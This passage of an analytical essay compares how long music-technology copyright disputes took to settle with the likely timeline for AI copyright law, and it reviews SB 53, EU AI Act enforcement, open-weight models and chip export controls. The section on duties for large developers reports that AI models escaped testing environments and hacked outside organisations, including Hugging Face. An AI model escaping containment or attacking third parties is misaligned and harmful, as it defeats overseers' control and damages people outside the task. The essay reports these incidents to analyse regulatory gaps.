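The EU also requires people who publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people or events) to disclose that they are fake. Personal use is exempt, and art and satire carry a lighter duty. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. From January 2027, its law will also require large online platforms to tell users about provenance data in the files they host, which would cover the failure that *The Washington Post* found.

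## How long the law took, and what that implies for AI

China, the EU and California already have rules on labelling AI output, but as of 5 November 2026 American courts had not decided whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works without permission (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Using the pending cases to estimate when the courts will decide requires guessing which cases will matter. Another approach is to look at how long earlier disputes lasted, as Rosenblatt and Singer did for six technologies that changed how people got music.

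### Six music technologies

They count from the year a technology became a mass medium for music to the last meaningful change in American law on it. Thomas Edison recorded sound in 1877, but they date records from 1901, when manufacturers could produce cylinders and discs in volume.

| Technology | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Phonograph records | 1901, mass production | 1971, Sound Recording Act | 70 |
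| Radio | 1924, national networks | 1995, act on digital radio royalties | 71 |
| Home taping | 1966, cassette recorders | 1984, Betamax ruling | 18 |
| Digital files | 1999, Napster | 2011, MP3tunes ruling | 12 |
| Interactive streaming | 2001, the first licensed services | 2018, Music Modernization Act | 17 |
| User uploads | 2005, YouTube | 2013, Viacom ruling | 8 |

Records took 70 years to get federal copyright because Congress had to create a new right. Existing federal law protected compositions but not recordings. Broadcasters and jukebox makers did not want to pay for playing records, music publishers did not want to share their income, and the musicians' union feared that a fixed royalty would weaken its bargaining power. In the late 1960s, unauthorised pressings of albums strengthened the labels' case. Broadcasters dropped their objections once the proposed right covered copying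 and selling records but not playing them on air.

The radio dispute continued because of that exception. In 1995 Congress made digital radio services pay for recordings, but ordinary AM and FM stations in the United States still pay labels and performers nothing. Small and medium-sized companies own most of those stations and lobby members of Congress from all over the country, while the record business is concentrated in four states. The law on radio stopped changing even though the labels had not got what they wanted.

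The 2011 ruling on digital files concerned MP3tunes, a service that let people store their music online and play it on other devices. A judge held that the statutory safe harbour covered the storage feature, so Apple, Google and Amazon could offer similar storage without another licence.

### From ChatGPT to a date

November 2022, when ChatGPT brought generative AI to a mass public, is a reasonable starting point for timing the law's response. The disputes over records and radio are poor guides to what comes next because they were largely about creating new rights, whereas authors suing AI companies rely mainly on their long-standing right to control copying.

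The three internet technologies are closer comparisons, at 8, 12 and 17 years. Their median of 12 years would put the last change in AI copyright law in 2034, with a range from 2030 to 2039. The median for all six technologies is 17.5 years, which would put it in 2040, but the range extends to 2093.

Rosenblatt and Singer do not make this forecast. They warn against drawing conclusions from so few cases and decline to predict legislation on AI.

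The warning can be put into numbers. Suppose AI is the same kind of case as the three internet technologies and nothing marks it in advance as faster or slower. Then it has a one in four chance of taking longer than all of them, and a one in four chance of taking less time than any of them. In general, the next case falls within the range of n earlier ones with probability

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

which is 50% for three cases and 71% for six. The range from 2030 to 2039 is therefore an even bet, before allowing for anything unusual about AI.

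The durations have generally shrunk over the past century, but that doesn't necessarily mean AI will take less than eight years. Part of the trend is unavoidable because newer technologies haven't existed long enough to have very long disputes. YouTube, for example, was only 21 years old in 2026. The durations for the internet technologies also didn't decline steadily, at 12, 17 and 8 years in the order the technologies began.

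### Moving the endpoints

The forecast depends on end dates chosen in hindsight, and Rosenblatt had changed one of them before the study came out. At a 2025 conference, he dated the end of the file-sharing dispute to the 2010 court order that closed LimeWire. He counted that as 11 years and called it the shortest time for any of the technologies (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025, *What's Past is Prologue*). In the published study, file sharing took 12 years and the shortest time was 8.

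The study cites the 2024 appeals court ruling against the internet provider Cox but not the Supreme Court's reversal in March 2026. The reversal changed the law by discarding the older test of material contribution to infringement. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, had asked the justices to keep that test (*Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026). Under Rosenblatt and Singer's stopping rule, the 2026 ruling should probably count, because it affects what providers owe when customers share files. The dispute would then have lasted 27 years.

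Start dates are also open to interpretation. MusicNet, pressplay and Rhapsody opened in 2001, but few people used them, and streaming grew quickly in the United States only after Spotify arrived there in 2011. A strict reading of the starting rule would date streaming from 2011 and reduce the time the law took from 17 years to 7.

The count for home taping covers two technologies, starting with audio cassettes and ending with a ruling on video recorders. The Betamax alone took 9 years, from 1975 to 1984. Audio taping alone could be counted as taking 26 years, ending in 1992, when Congress protected people who copied music at home.

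The next table shows how the forecast for AI moves when one or two of these dates change.

| Change to the published dates | Internet technologies, in years | Median forecast | Range | Median forecast from all six |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| None | 8, 12, 17 | 2034 | 2030–2039 | 2040 |
| File sharing ends with LimeWire | 8, 11, 17 | 2033 | 2030–2039 | 2040 |
| Streaming starts with Spotify's US launch | 7, 8, 12 | 2030 | 2029–2034 | 2037 |
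| Betamax replaces home taping | 8, 12, 17 | 2034 | 2030–2039 | 2037 |
| Uploads end with the 2019 EU directive | 12, 14, 17 | 2036 | 2034–2039 | 2040 |
| Uploads end when the last EU state adopts it, in 2024 | 12, 17, 19 | 2039 | 2034–2041 | 2041 |
| File sharing ends with Cox | 8, 17, 27 | 2039 | 2030–2049 | 2045 |
| Cox and the 2024 EU date together | 17, 19, 27 | 2041 | 2039–2049 | 2045 |

The internet-era forecast ranges from 2030 to 2041, depending on a few defensible choices. Nobody can say which row is right, but the 2034 forecast is more likely to be too early than too late. Later events, such as a new ruling or statute, can lengthen a dispute that seemed to be over but can't shorten it. If Congress had passed the notice-and-staydown bill in 2021, for example, the eight years for user uploads would have become 16.

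Disputes outside music give similar figures. Google Books took about 12 years, from the library agreements of 2004 to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the authors' appeal in 2016. The Betamax took 9 years, which is also within the range for the internet technologies. These cases make it less likely that the music industry was unusually slow, but even with two more cases the sample is small.

### Why rights holders stop fighting

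Rosenblatt and Singer think the law often stops changing because rights holders lose interest once their income moves to a newer technology. When the Supreme Court ruled on home taping in 1984, record companies were already selling compact discs, which customers could not record on at first. Compact discs overtook cassettes in revenue in 1990, and by the mid-2000s cassettes earned almost nothing.

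Downloads followed the same pattern. Spotify reached the United States in 2011, the year of the MP3tunes ruling. By 2016, streaming revenue had grown more than fivefold and download revenue had almost halved. The copyright industries' campaign over user uploads faded after 2022, when AI became their main concern.

This explanation does not fit every case. Congress settled the streaming dispute in 2018 because streaming had become the music industry's main source of income, which gave publishers and services a strong reason to compromise. Sony and other music companies sued Cox the same year over file sharing from 2013 and 2014. The market had changed by then, but the possible statutory damages still made a lawsuit worthwhile.

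AI disputes would fade as cassette disputes did only if a newer technology earned rights holders more money. Rosenblatt and Singer doubt that one will arrive soon. About 16 years passed between YouTube's launch and the first AI music generators for consumers, about as long as the gaps between cassettes and compact discs and between compact discs and Napster. Another gap of that length would end around 2038.

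Even then, a new format might not help. Bobby Rosenbloum, a lawyer who negotiates music licences for digital services, pointed out at the 2025 conference that earlier inventions threatened how works were distributed, whereas AI competes with the works themselves. Streaming services typically divide a pool of money according to plays, so a popular AI-generated song takes income from human musicians. Record companies left cassettes behind by selling compact discs, but makers of AI music could release songs in any new format too.

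Rosenblatt and Singer suggest that court rulings and licensing deals are more likely to end the fight. At the conference, Singer argued that record companies would make deals more readily than in 1999, when compact disc sales were at their peak and executives saw little need to experiment. Slowing streaming growth in the United States, Britain and Germany now gives them more reason to look for new income. Singer advises the American record industry's trade body on AI, so he may be reporting its intentions as much as predicting its behaviour.

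Rosenbloum was less optimistic, because record labels and music publishers have never agreed on how to divide the value of a song between the recording and the composition. Streaming services could use compositions under a compulsory licence without such an agreement, but no compulsory licence covers AI training, so a developer that wants every song would have to negotiate with every rights holder.

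Deals can also end a legal dispute without answering the legal question behind it. If the large labels, studios and newspapers all signed licences, individual authors might be left with unsettled law and too little money to test it in court.

### Rulings, payments and final rules

Rights holders are sometimes paid before the law is settled. The years in brackets count from each technology's start.

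| Technology | First major ruling | First large payment or revenue deal | Last change in American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video recorders, 1975 | 1979 (4) | None from recorder makers | 1984 (9) |
| File sharing, 1999 | 2000 (1) | 2006, Kazaa's lawsuit settlement (7) | 2011 (12) or 2026 (27) |
| Songwriters' streaming royalties, 2001 | No leading ruling | 2016, Spotify's deal with publishers (15) | 2018 (17) |
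| YouTube, 2005 | 2010 (5) | 2006, Warner Music's contract (1) | 2013 (8) |
| Generative AI, 2022 | 2025 (3) | 2025, Anthropic's lawsuit settlement (3) | Not yet known |

The order of deals and court rulings differs from case to case. YouTube agreed to share advertising revenue with Warner four years before a judge ruled on its liability, because it wanted Warner's catalogue. File-sharing companies paid only after losing in court. Film studios never received a royalty on video recorders, though they earned a great deal from cassettes.

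AI companies have paid sooner than most of their predecessors, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion far exceeds anything the file-sharing companies paid. But that money was for pirated copies, and the legality of training remains unsettled. Parts of a dispute can be settled decades apart. An appeals court decided in 1925 that a radio broadcast of a song was a public performance, but a right to payment for recordings came only in 1995. Disputes over piracy, training and what chatbots reproduce may also be settled at different times, so a single date for "AI and copyright" could be misleading.

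Four years in, the earlier disputes were at very different stages. In late 1979 the film studios had just lost their trial against Sony, and the result would change twice on appeal before it was final. In 2003 Napster had closed, but other file-sharing companies would soon win in an appeals court and then lose in the Supreme Court. In 2005 streaming services were failing commercially, and the missing payments to songwriters had attracted little attention. In 2009 YouTube was matching uploads automatically and waiting for the first ruling in Viacom's lawsuit against it.

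AI companies have faced far more lawsuits than the companies behind any of these technologies had at the same age. The first American decision on fair use and AI training data came in February 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters against the legal search company Ross, after largely refusing in 2023 to decide the case without a trial. Ross was not a generative AI company, and it had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of being sued, according to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026). Lawsuits over AI training therefore began before ChatGPT, so counting from 2022 makes the courts look slightly faster than they were.

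First rulings are more reliable than the later reversals suggest. The first trial judges ruled for Sony, against Napster and for YouTube, and each of those results survived, although Sony and YouTube had setbacks on appeal. Composers did better than their first rulings suggested because Congress gave them a royalty on mechanical copies in 1909, a year after they lost in the Supreme Court. The early AI rulings are mixed. In June 2025, two judges in California ruled that training chatbots on books was fair use on the evidence before them, while Judge Bibas ruled against Ross on fair use without a trial, and Ross lost again on appeal.

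The most important pending ruling may be Judge Sidney Stein's in the New York cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. If he rules early in 2027 and appeals take about as long as they did in earlier cases, the New York cases would end between 2029 and 2033. Google Books took about two and a half years from the trial judge's fair use ruling to the end of the case, Sony a little over four, and Cox more than six from the jury's verdict. The parties could also settle, as they did in Anthropic's case, and Congress could still change whatever rule the courts adopt.

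### How published predictions have fared

Most published predictions about AI and copyright concern the next ruling rather than the final one. In April 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court sided with UpCodes, a company that had copied technical standards. In *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, Robertson (2026) thought the decision might show AI companies a way to win, but warned that it might not be easy to apply to them. The warning was sound, since the same court ruled against Ross in September.

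Predictions based on the judges' questions did better. After the Ross hearing in June, *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) suggested that the judges might confront fair use directly, not only whether copyright protected Westlaw's headnotes. The judges decided both points. The law firm Sterne Kessler, in *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, detected scepticism that a system serving the same purpose as the original could qualify as fair use, and Ross lost largely for that reason. Both were short-range predictions by people who had just heard the judges speak, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast the law ten years ahead.

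Singer expected record companies to make deals, and some have. Universal signed a contract with Udio and Warner signed one with Suno, though Suno still faced other music lawsuits in late 2026.

Other predictions remain untested. Judge Vince Chhabria expected authors with good evidence of lost sales to beat AI companies in many cases, but no court has yet decided such a case against a generative AI company. Annemarie Bridy, a copyright lawyer at Google, argued at the conference that training has a much stronger fair use defence than file sharing because it produces new tools and new works. After the Ross appeal, Madigan (2026) took the opposite view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group. Bridy and Madigan both work for organisations with a stake in the answer.

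None of these predictions includes a year in which the law will settle. The first test of the historical forecast comes in November 2030, when AI will have had the eight years that the law on user uploads took to settle. Even if the courts have answered the main questions by then, it will take several more years with little change to show that the law has settled.

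## Which AI rules resemble which past cases

Settled rules can still be widely ignored. The table below compares the earlier conflicts on the features most likely to explain who obeyed the rules.

| Case | Who had to obey | Who controlled the copy or device | Did obeying pay? | How violations came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home taping, 1975–84 | Millions of households | Households | No | They rarely did | The Supreme Court made time-shifting lawful |
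| Recorder levy and copy limits, 1992 | Makers of digital recorders | Makers | Yes, with immunity from lawsuits | Product tests | Makers complied, and copying moved to computers |
| DVD licence, from the 1990s | Makers of players | Makers | Yes, with the keys to play discs | Product tests | Makers complied, but one program unlocked the discs |
| Macrovision mandate, 1998 | Makers of VHS recorders | Makers | Yes, with access to American shops | Product tests | Easy to enforce, but late |
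| Napster's filter, 2001 | One company | Users | Only if licences followed | Searches of the network | The service closed |
| Lawsuits against file sharers, 2003–08 | Tens of millions of people | Users | No | Investigators joined the networks | A brief fall in downloading |
| Notices to internet providers | Providers such as Cox | Subscribers | No, it cost them customers | Notices from monitoring firms | Cox won in the Supreme Court |
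| Content ID, from 2007 | One platform | YouTube | Yes, with advertising revenue | Automatic matching | More than $12 billion for rights holders, and many wrong claims |
| Licences for compositions, from 2021 | Streaming services | Services | Yes, with every song and less legal risk | Monthly reports | Services pay, but about one dollar in seven has not reached its owner |
| Robots.txt and search | A few search engines | Search engines | Yes, at little cost | Server records | Mostly obeyed |
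| Payment for news | Google and Meta | Platforms | For Google more than for Meta | In public | Google paid in France and Canada, and Meta dropped news in Canada |
| Robots.txt and AI | Dozens of AI companies | AI companies | Rarely | Server records, unless a crawler hides | Mixed |

In six of the twelve cases, a few companies controlled the copy or the device and gained something by obeying the rule, and they largely complied in all six. Having only a few visible companies to regulate was not enough without both control and a reason to obey. Napster was a single company that wanted to please the record labels, but the files were on its users' computers. Cox could close an account but could not see or delete what its subscribers had copied. Meta fully controlled its own pages and dropped news in Canada because it lost little by doing so.

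The pattern was drawn from these cases, so they cannot also prove it, and once a company has obeyed a rule, it is easy to find something the company gained. Photocopying, which is not in the table, offers a fairer test. According to Samuelson, a clearing house came to license copying by commercial firms and the sets of readings that copy shops sold to students. After Texaco's defeat, people worried that publishers would also sue teachers and force them to buy licenses for photocopying, but this did not happen. Publishers did sue Georgia State University over book chapters posted online, with only partial success. Companies with money and a fixed address paid, and rights holders mostly left teachers alone, as the pattern would predict.

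There are exceptions. Many British internet users gave up some piracy after the large website blocks of 2014, even though the country had millions of users and piracy was free. The blocks bound only a few internet providers, and by then there were good legal alternatives to piracy. Makers of digital recorders obeyed the 1992 act, but it achieved almost nothing because Congress had regulated the wrong machines. Companies can also change their place in the table, as Grokster did by designing software it could not control.

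### Is AI like file sharing?

How far these cases apply to AI is disputed. Lyons (2024), in *Generative AI's Napster Moment*, expected AI to follow online music, with lawsuits leading to payments for copyright owners. Lyons also warned that licence fees could keep out new companies and favour those that already own large collections of data.

Annemarie Bridy, a copyright lawyer at Google, rejected the comparison with file sharing at the 2025 conference panel published by Rosenblatt and colleagues. Bridy argued that AI training has the stronger fair use defence, that AI helps people make new works, and that file sharing was a single application, while AI is a platform on which people will build many thousands of applications.

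The first two reasons affect whether courts will impose a rule at all, while the third affects enforcement even if rights holders win. A judge could shut down Grokster without harming many people who used it for anything but copying music, but shutting down a chatbot would also stop people from using it to write code or letters. Judges have so far ruled on narrower matters, such as Anthropic's library of pirated books and the lyrics of nine German songs.

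Howie Singer, who advises the record industry's trade body, replied that the record companies had lost several file-sharing cases before they won in the Supreme Court, so early rulings for AI companies may not last. Bridy pointed out that the companies had beaten Napster right away. Both are right, because the companies' defeats came later, against services without a central index. Singer also said that Midjourney's pictures of Batman were hard to reconcile with the claim that AI doesn't harm the market for the originals.

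Samuelson sorts the cases by what people did with the copies. Photocopiers, home taping and file sharing gave ordinary people copies to read, watch or hear. AI training uses works as data, which makes it more like Google Books. That comparison favours AI companies, but Google Books could not write books that competed with the ones it scanned. Samuelson accepts that the use of pirated books and the theory of market dilution could challenge the comparison.

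Others think rights holders have raised false alarms before. EFF (2026) cites the composer John Philip Sousa, who warned in 1906 that the player piano and the gramophone would destroy music, and the portrait painters who feared the camera. *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'* (Slater and Sinnreich, 2025) adds a fifteenth-century Venetian friar who complained that printers were flooding the market, publishers who feared paperbacks, and a musicians' union that feared synthesizers. In each case the market grew. Slater and Sinnreich also quote an estimate by Will Page, Spotify's former chief economist, that more music now comes out in a day than in all of 1989, yet investors pay more than ever for old song catalogues. Slater spent 15 years on Google's public policy team.

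Rights holders reply that some of the losses were real. Singer noted that, after inflation, the music industry still earns less than it did at the peak of the CD. Neither EFF nor Slater and Sinnreich discuss file sharing, the case where the alarm was best supported. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by more than a third between 2000 and 2014, though partly because customers bought single songs instead of albums. Losses to particular groups may also not show up in industry totals. Thousands of American cinema musicians lost their jobs to sound films around 1930, while the film business prospered.

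### Duties on large developers

Lawmakers have had a similar argument about AI safety. In 2024 eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about a state bill on advanced AI, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom vetoed the bill, then signed a narrower one, SB 53, in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

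California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), while the EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. Few companies train on that scale. SB 53 requires the largest of these companies to publish a framework for managing severe risks, follow it and report serious incidents. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices while giving the state power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

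The closest past case is the rule that internet providers must close the accounts of repeat infringers. Providers wrote their own policies and judged whether they had followed them. Cox hardly ever closed an account for piracy, and proving this took years of litigation. If AI developers behave the same way, they will publish their frameworks on time, and the disputes will be over whether the developers followed them.

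The first public accusation under SB 53 fits that forecast. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

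The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in the law. California said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The act's definition of a reportable incident depends mainly on death, injury or catastrophic risk, and a break-in at a company's servers need not involve any of them. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that weak safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

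Older, general laws may produce results before the new AI statutes do. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT under consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance law, according to PPC Land (2026). Film studios and record companies also began with existing law when they sued Sony and Napster.

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing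 formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers models that escape during a test.

The penalties differ greatly in size. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). California would have to prove at least 1,500 violations to collect the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid for its pirated books. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, so a company with $50 billion in sales could be fined the same amount. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, its spokesman Thomas Regnier stressed in September, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

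Large developers may also gain from obeying AI rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have wanted to repair its reputation. A rule that costs every developer about the same is also easier for a large company to bear than for a small rival. Samuelson makes the same point about compulsory licences for AI training, which established firms might welcome as a barrier to newcomers.

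The comparison with internet providers fails when it comes to detecting violations. Record companies paid a monitoring firm to catch Cox's subscribers infringing copyright, but nobody has a similar financial reason to watch AI laboratories. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states told OpenAI in a letter that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The letter cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking for a week.

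The AI Office has tried to fill this gap with a complaint form for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. Those companies most resemble the record labels, since a badly documented model costs them money. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which warns that the act's strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves and asks the EU to check their figures on computing power and test results.

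### Limits on open-weight models

A developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it gives up that control when it publishes the weights, as a film studio did when it sold DVDs. The closest past cases are DeCSS, the program that unlocked DVDs, and LimeWire, whose published code stayed in use in FrostWire after a judge shut LimeWire down. They suggest that a rule can bind the few companies able to train a powerful model until they release its weights, but will have little effect on people who have already downloaded them. A recall order could remove a model from official sites, but other copies would remain unless the people holding them chose to delete them.

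There is little enforcement to judge, because governments have mostly chosen not to restrict open-weight models. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring them rather than limiting their release. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose systemic risks. Many leading open-weight models also come from China, where American and European regulators have no more power than American courts had over Kazaa's owners in Vanuatu.

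The largest models are less like films. Anyone can play a copied film on an old laptop, but a very large model needs expensive chips, so many people use one through a hosting company. Regulators could order hosting companies to remove a model, as British courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites. That would probably stop casual users, but a criminal group or a foreign government could run its own copy.

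### Controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first sale is easy to police because Nvidia designs most of the chips and has a lot to lose. The chips then pass through server makers, resellers and data centres in other countries, which are harder to watch and can profit from breaking the rule. Nvidia's position is much like that of digital recorder makers in 1992, and these other companies are in much the same position as the households that copied music. For years the chip rules also let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not import, a gap like the exemption for hard drives in the 1992 Audio Home Recording Act.

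The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors have caught some of them. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California with shipping chips worth tens of millions of dollars through Singapore and Malaysia. That December, prosecutors announced that the owner of a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a case over at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the middle estimate for 2024 alone.

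The rule also changed. On the day prosecutors announced the Texas case, President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the models involved, the H200, to approved customers in China. Loosening a rule can therefore improve compliance without any change in behaviour, as happened when the Supreme Court ruled that Betamax owners had been acting lawfully.

People can copy films and songs at home but not chips, so partial enforcement is worth more for chips than it was for music. If controls stop 80% of the chips a buyer wants, the buyer has only a fifth of the computing power they wanted, whereas everyone can still get a song when a filter stops 99.4% of its copies.

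Several proposals would build compliance into the hardware. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to verify their location. One method works by timing messages:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

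Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of a request must come from a chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the chip's key. Disconnecting the chip from the internet would stop the checks, so a regulator would have to treat a missing reply as a warning.

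The closest past case to a law on AI chips is the Macrovision mandate of 1998, which forced every maker of VHS recorders to build machines that responded to the same signal. It suggests that Nvidia and its few competitors would obey a law that bound them all, but that the law would do little about hardware already sold. The record of DVDs and the Nintendo Switch suggests a second risk, which is that a chip's owner, who has physical possession of it and may have a government's resources, could find a flaw that works on every chip of that design.

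Buyers may also refuse such chips. The record companies' plan for music players that check for watermarks faced the same problem. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in a chip made for their market, and Nvidia replied publicly that its products had none and should have none. Chinese buyers can also turn to Huawei, which doesn't have to follow American mandates.

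### When one violation is too many

Copyright owners could tolerate imperfect enforcement because each illegal copy did little damage. YouTube misses some pirated films, and streaming has never ended piracy, but the industries that depend on these services still earn billions. Some AI rules, however, are meant to prevent a single severe event, such as an attack on a power grid or the release of a dangerous virus.

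Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 1,000 people try to break a rule and enforcement stops 99.4% of them, as Napster's filter did with songs. Six succeed. If each violation costs a copyright owner $10, the loss is $60 instead of $10,000, and almost anyone would call that a success. If each violation instead has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

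1 − (1 − 0.1)^6 = 47%

To bring that chance down to 10%, enforcement has to stop 99.9% of the attempts. A compliance rate that satisfied the music industry could therefore be far too low for a rule against catastrophic misuse.

Money is also a weaker remedy for a catastrophe than for copyright infringement. Anthropic could roughly compensate authors for its pirated books years later, but no fine on a developer would undo a pandemic, and the damage might exceed the company's assets. SB 53 relies mainly on published plans, incident reports and penalties after the fact.

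Despite this difference, the copyright cases are a fair guide to rules on labels for generated pictures, opt-outs from training and summaries of training data, because these rules can all do some good even if only most companies comply.

Inspectors enforcing rules against severe events can examine a model before millions of people use it, because only a few companies can now train the most capable models. Copyright enforcement never had this advantage. In August 2026, the EU gained the power to evaluate models before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The unit that would do the testing had 36 staff when that power took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).
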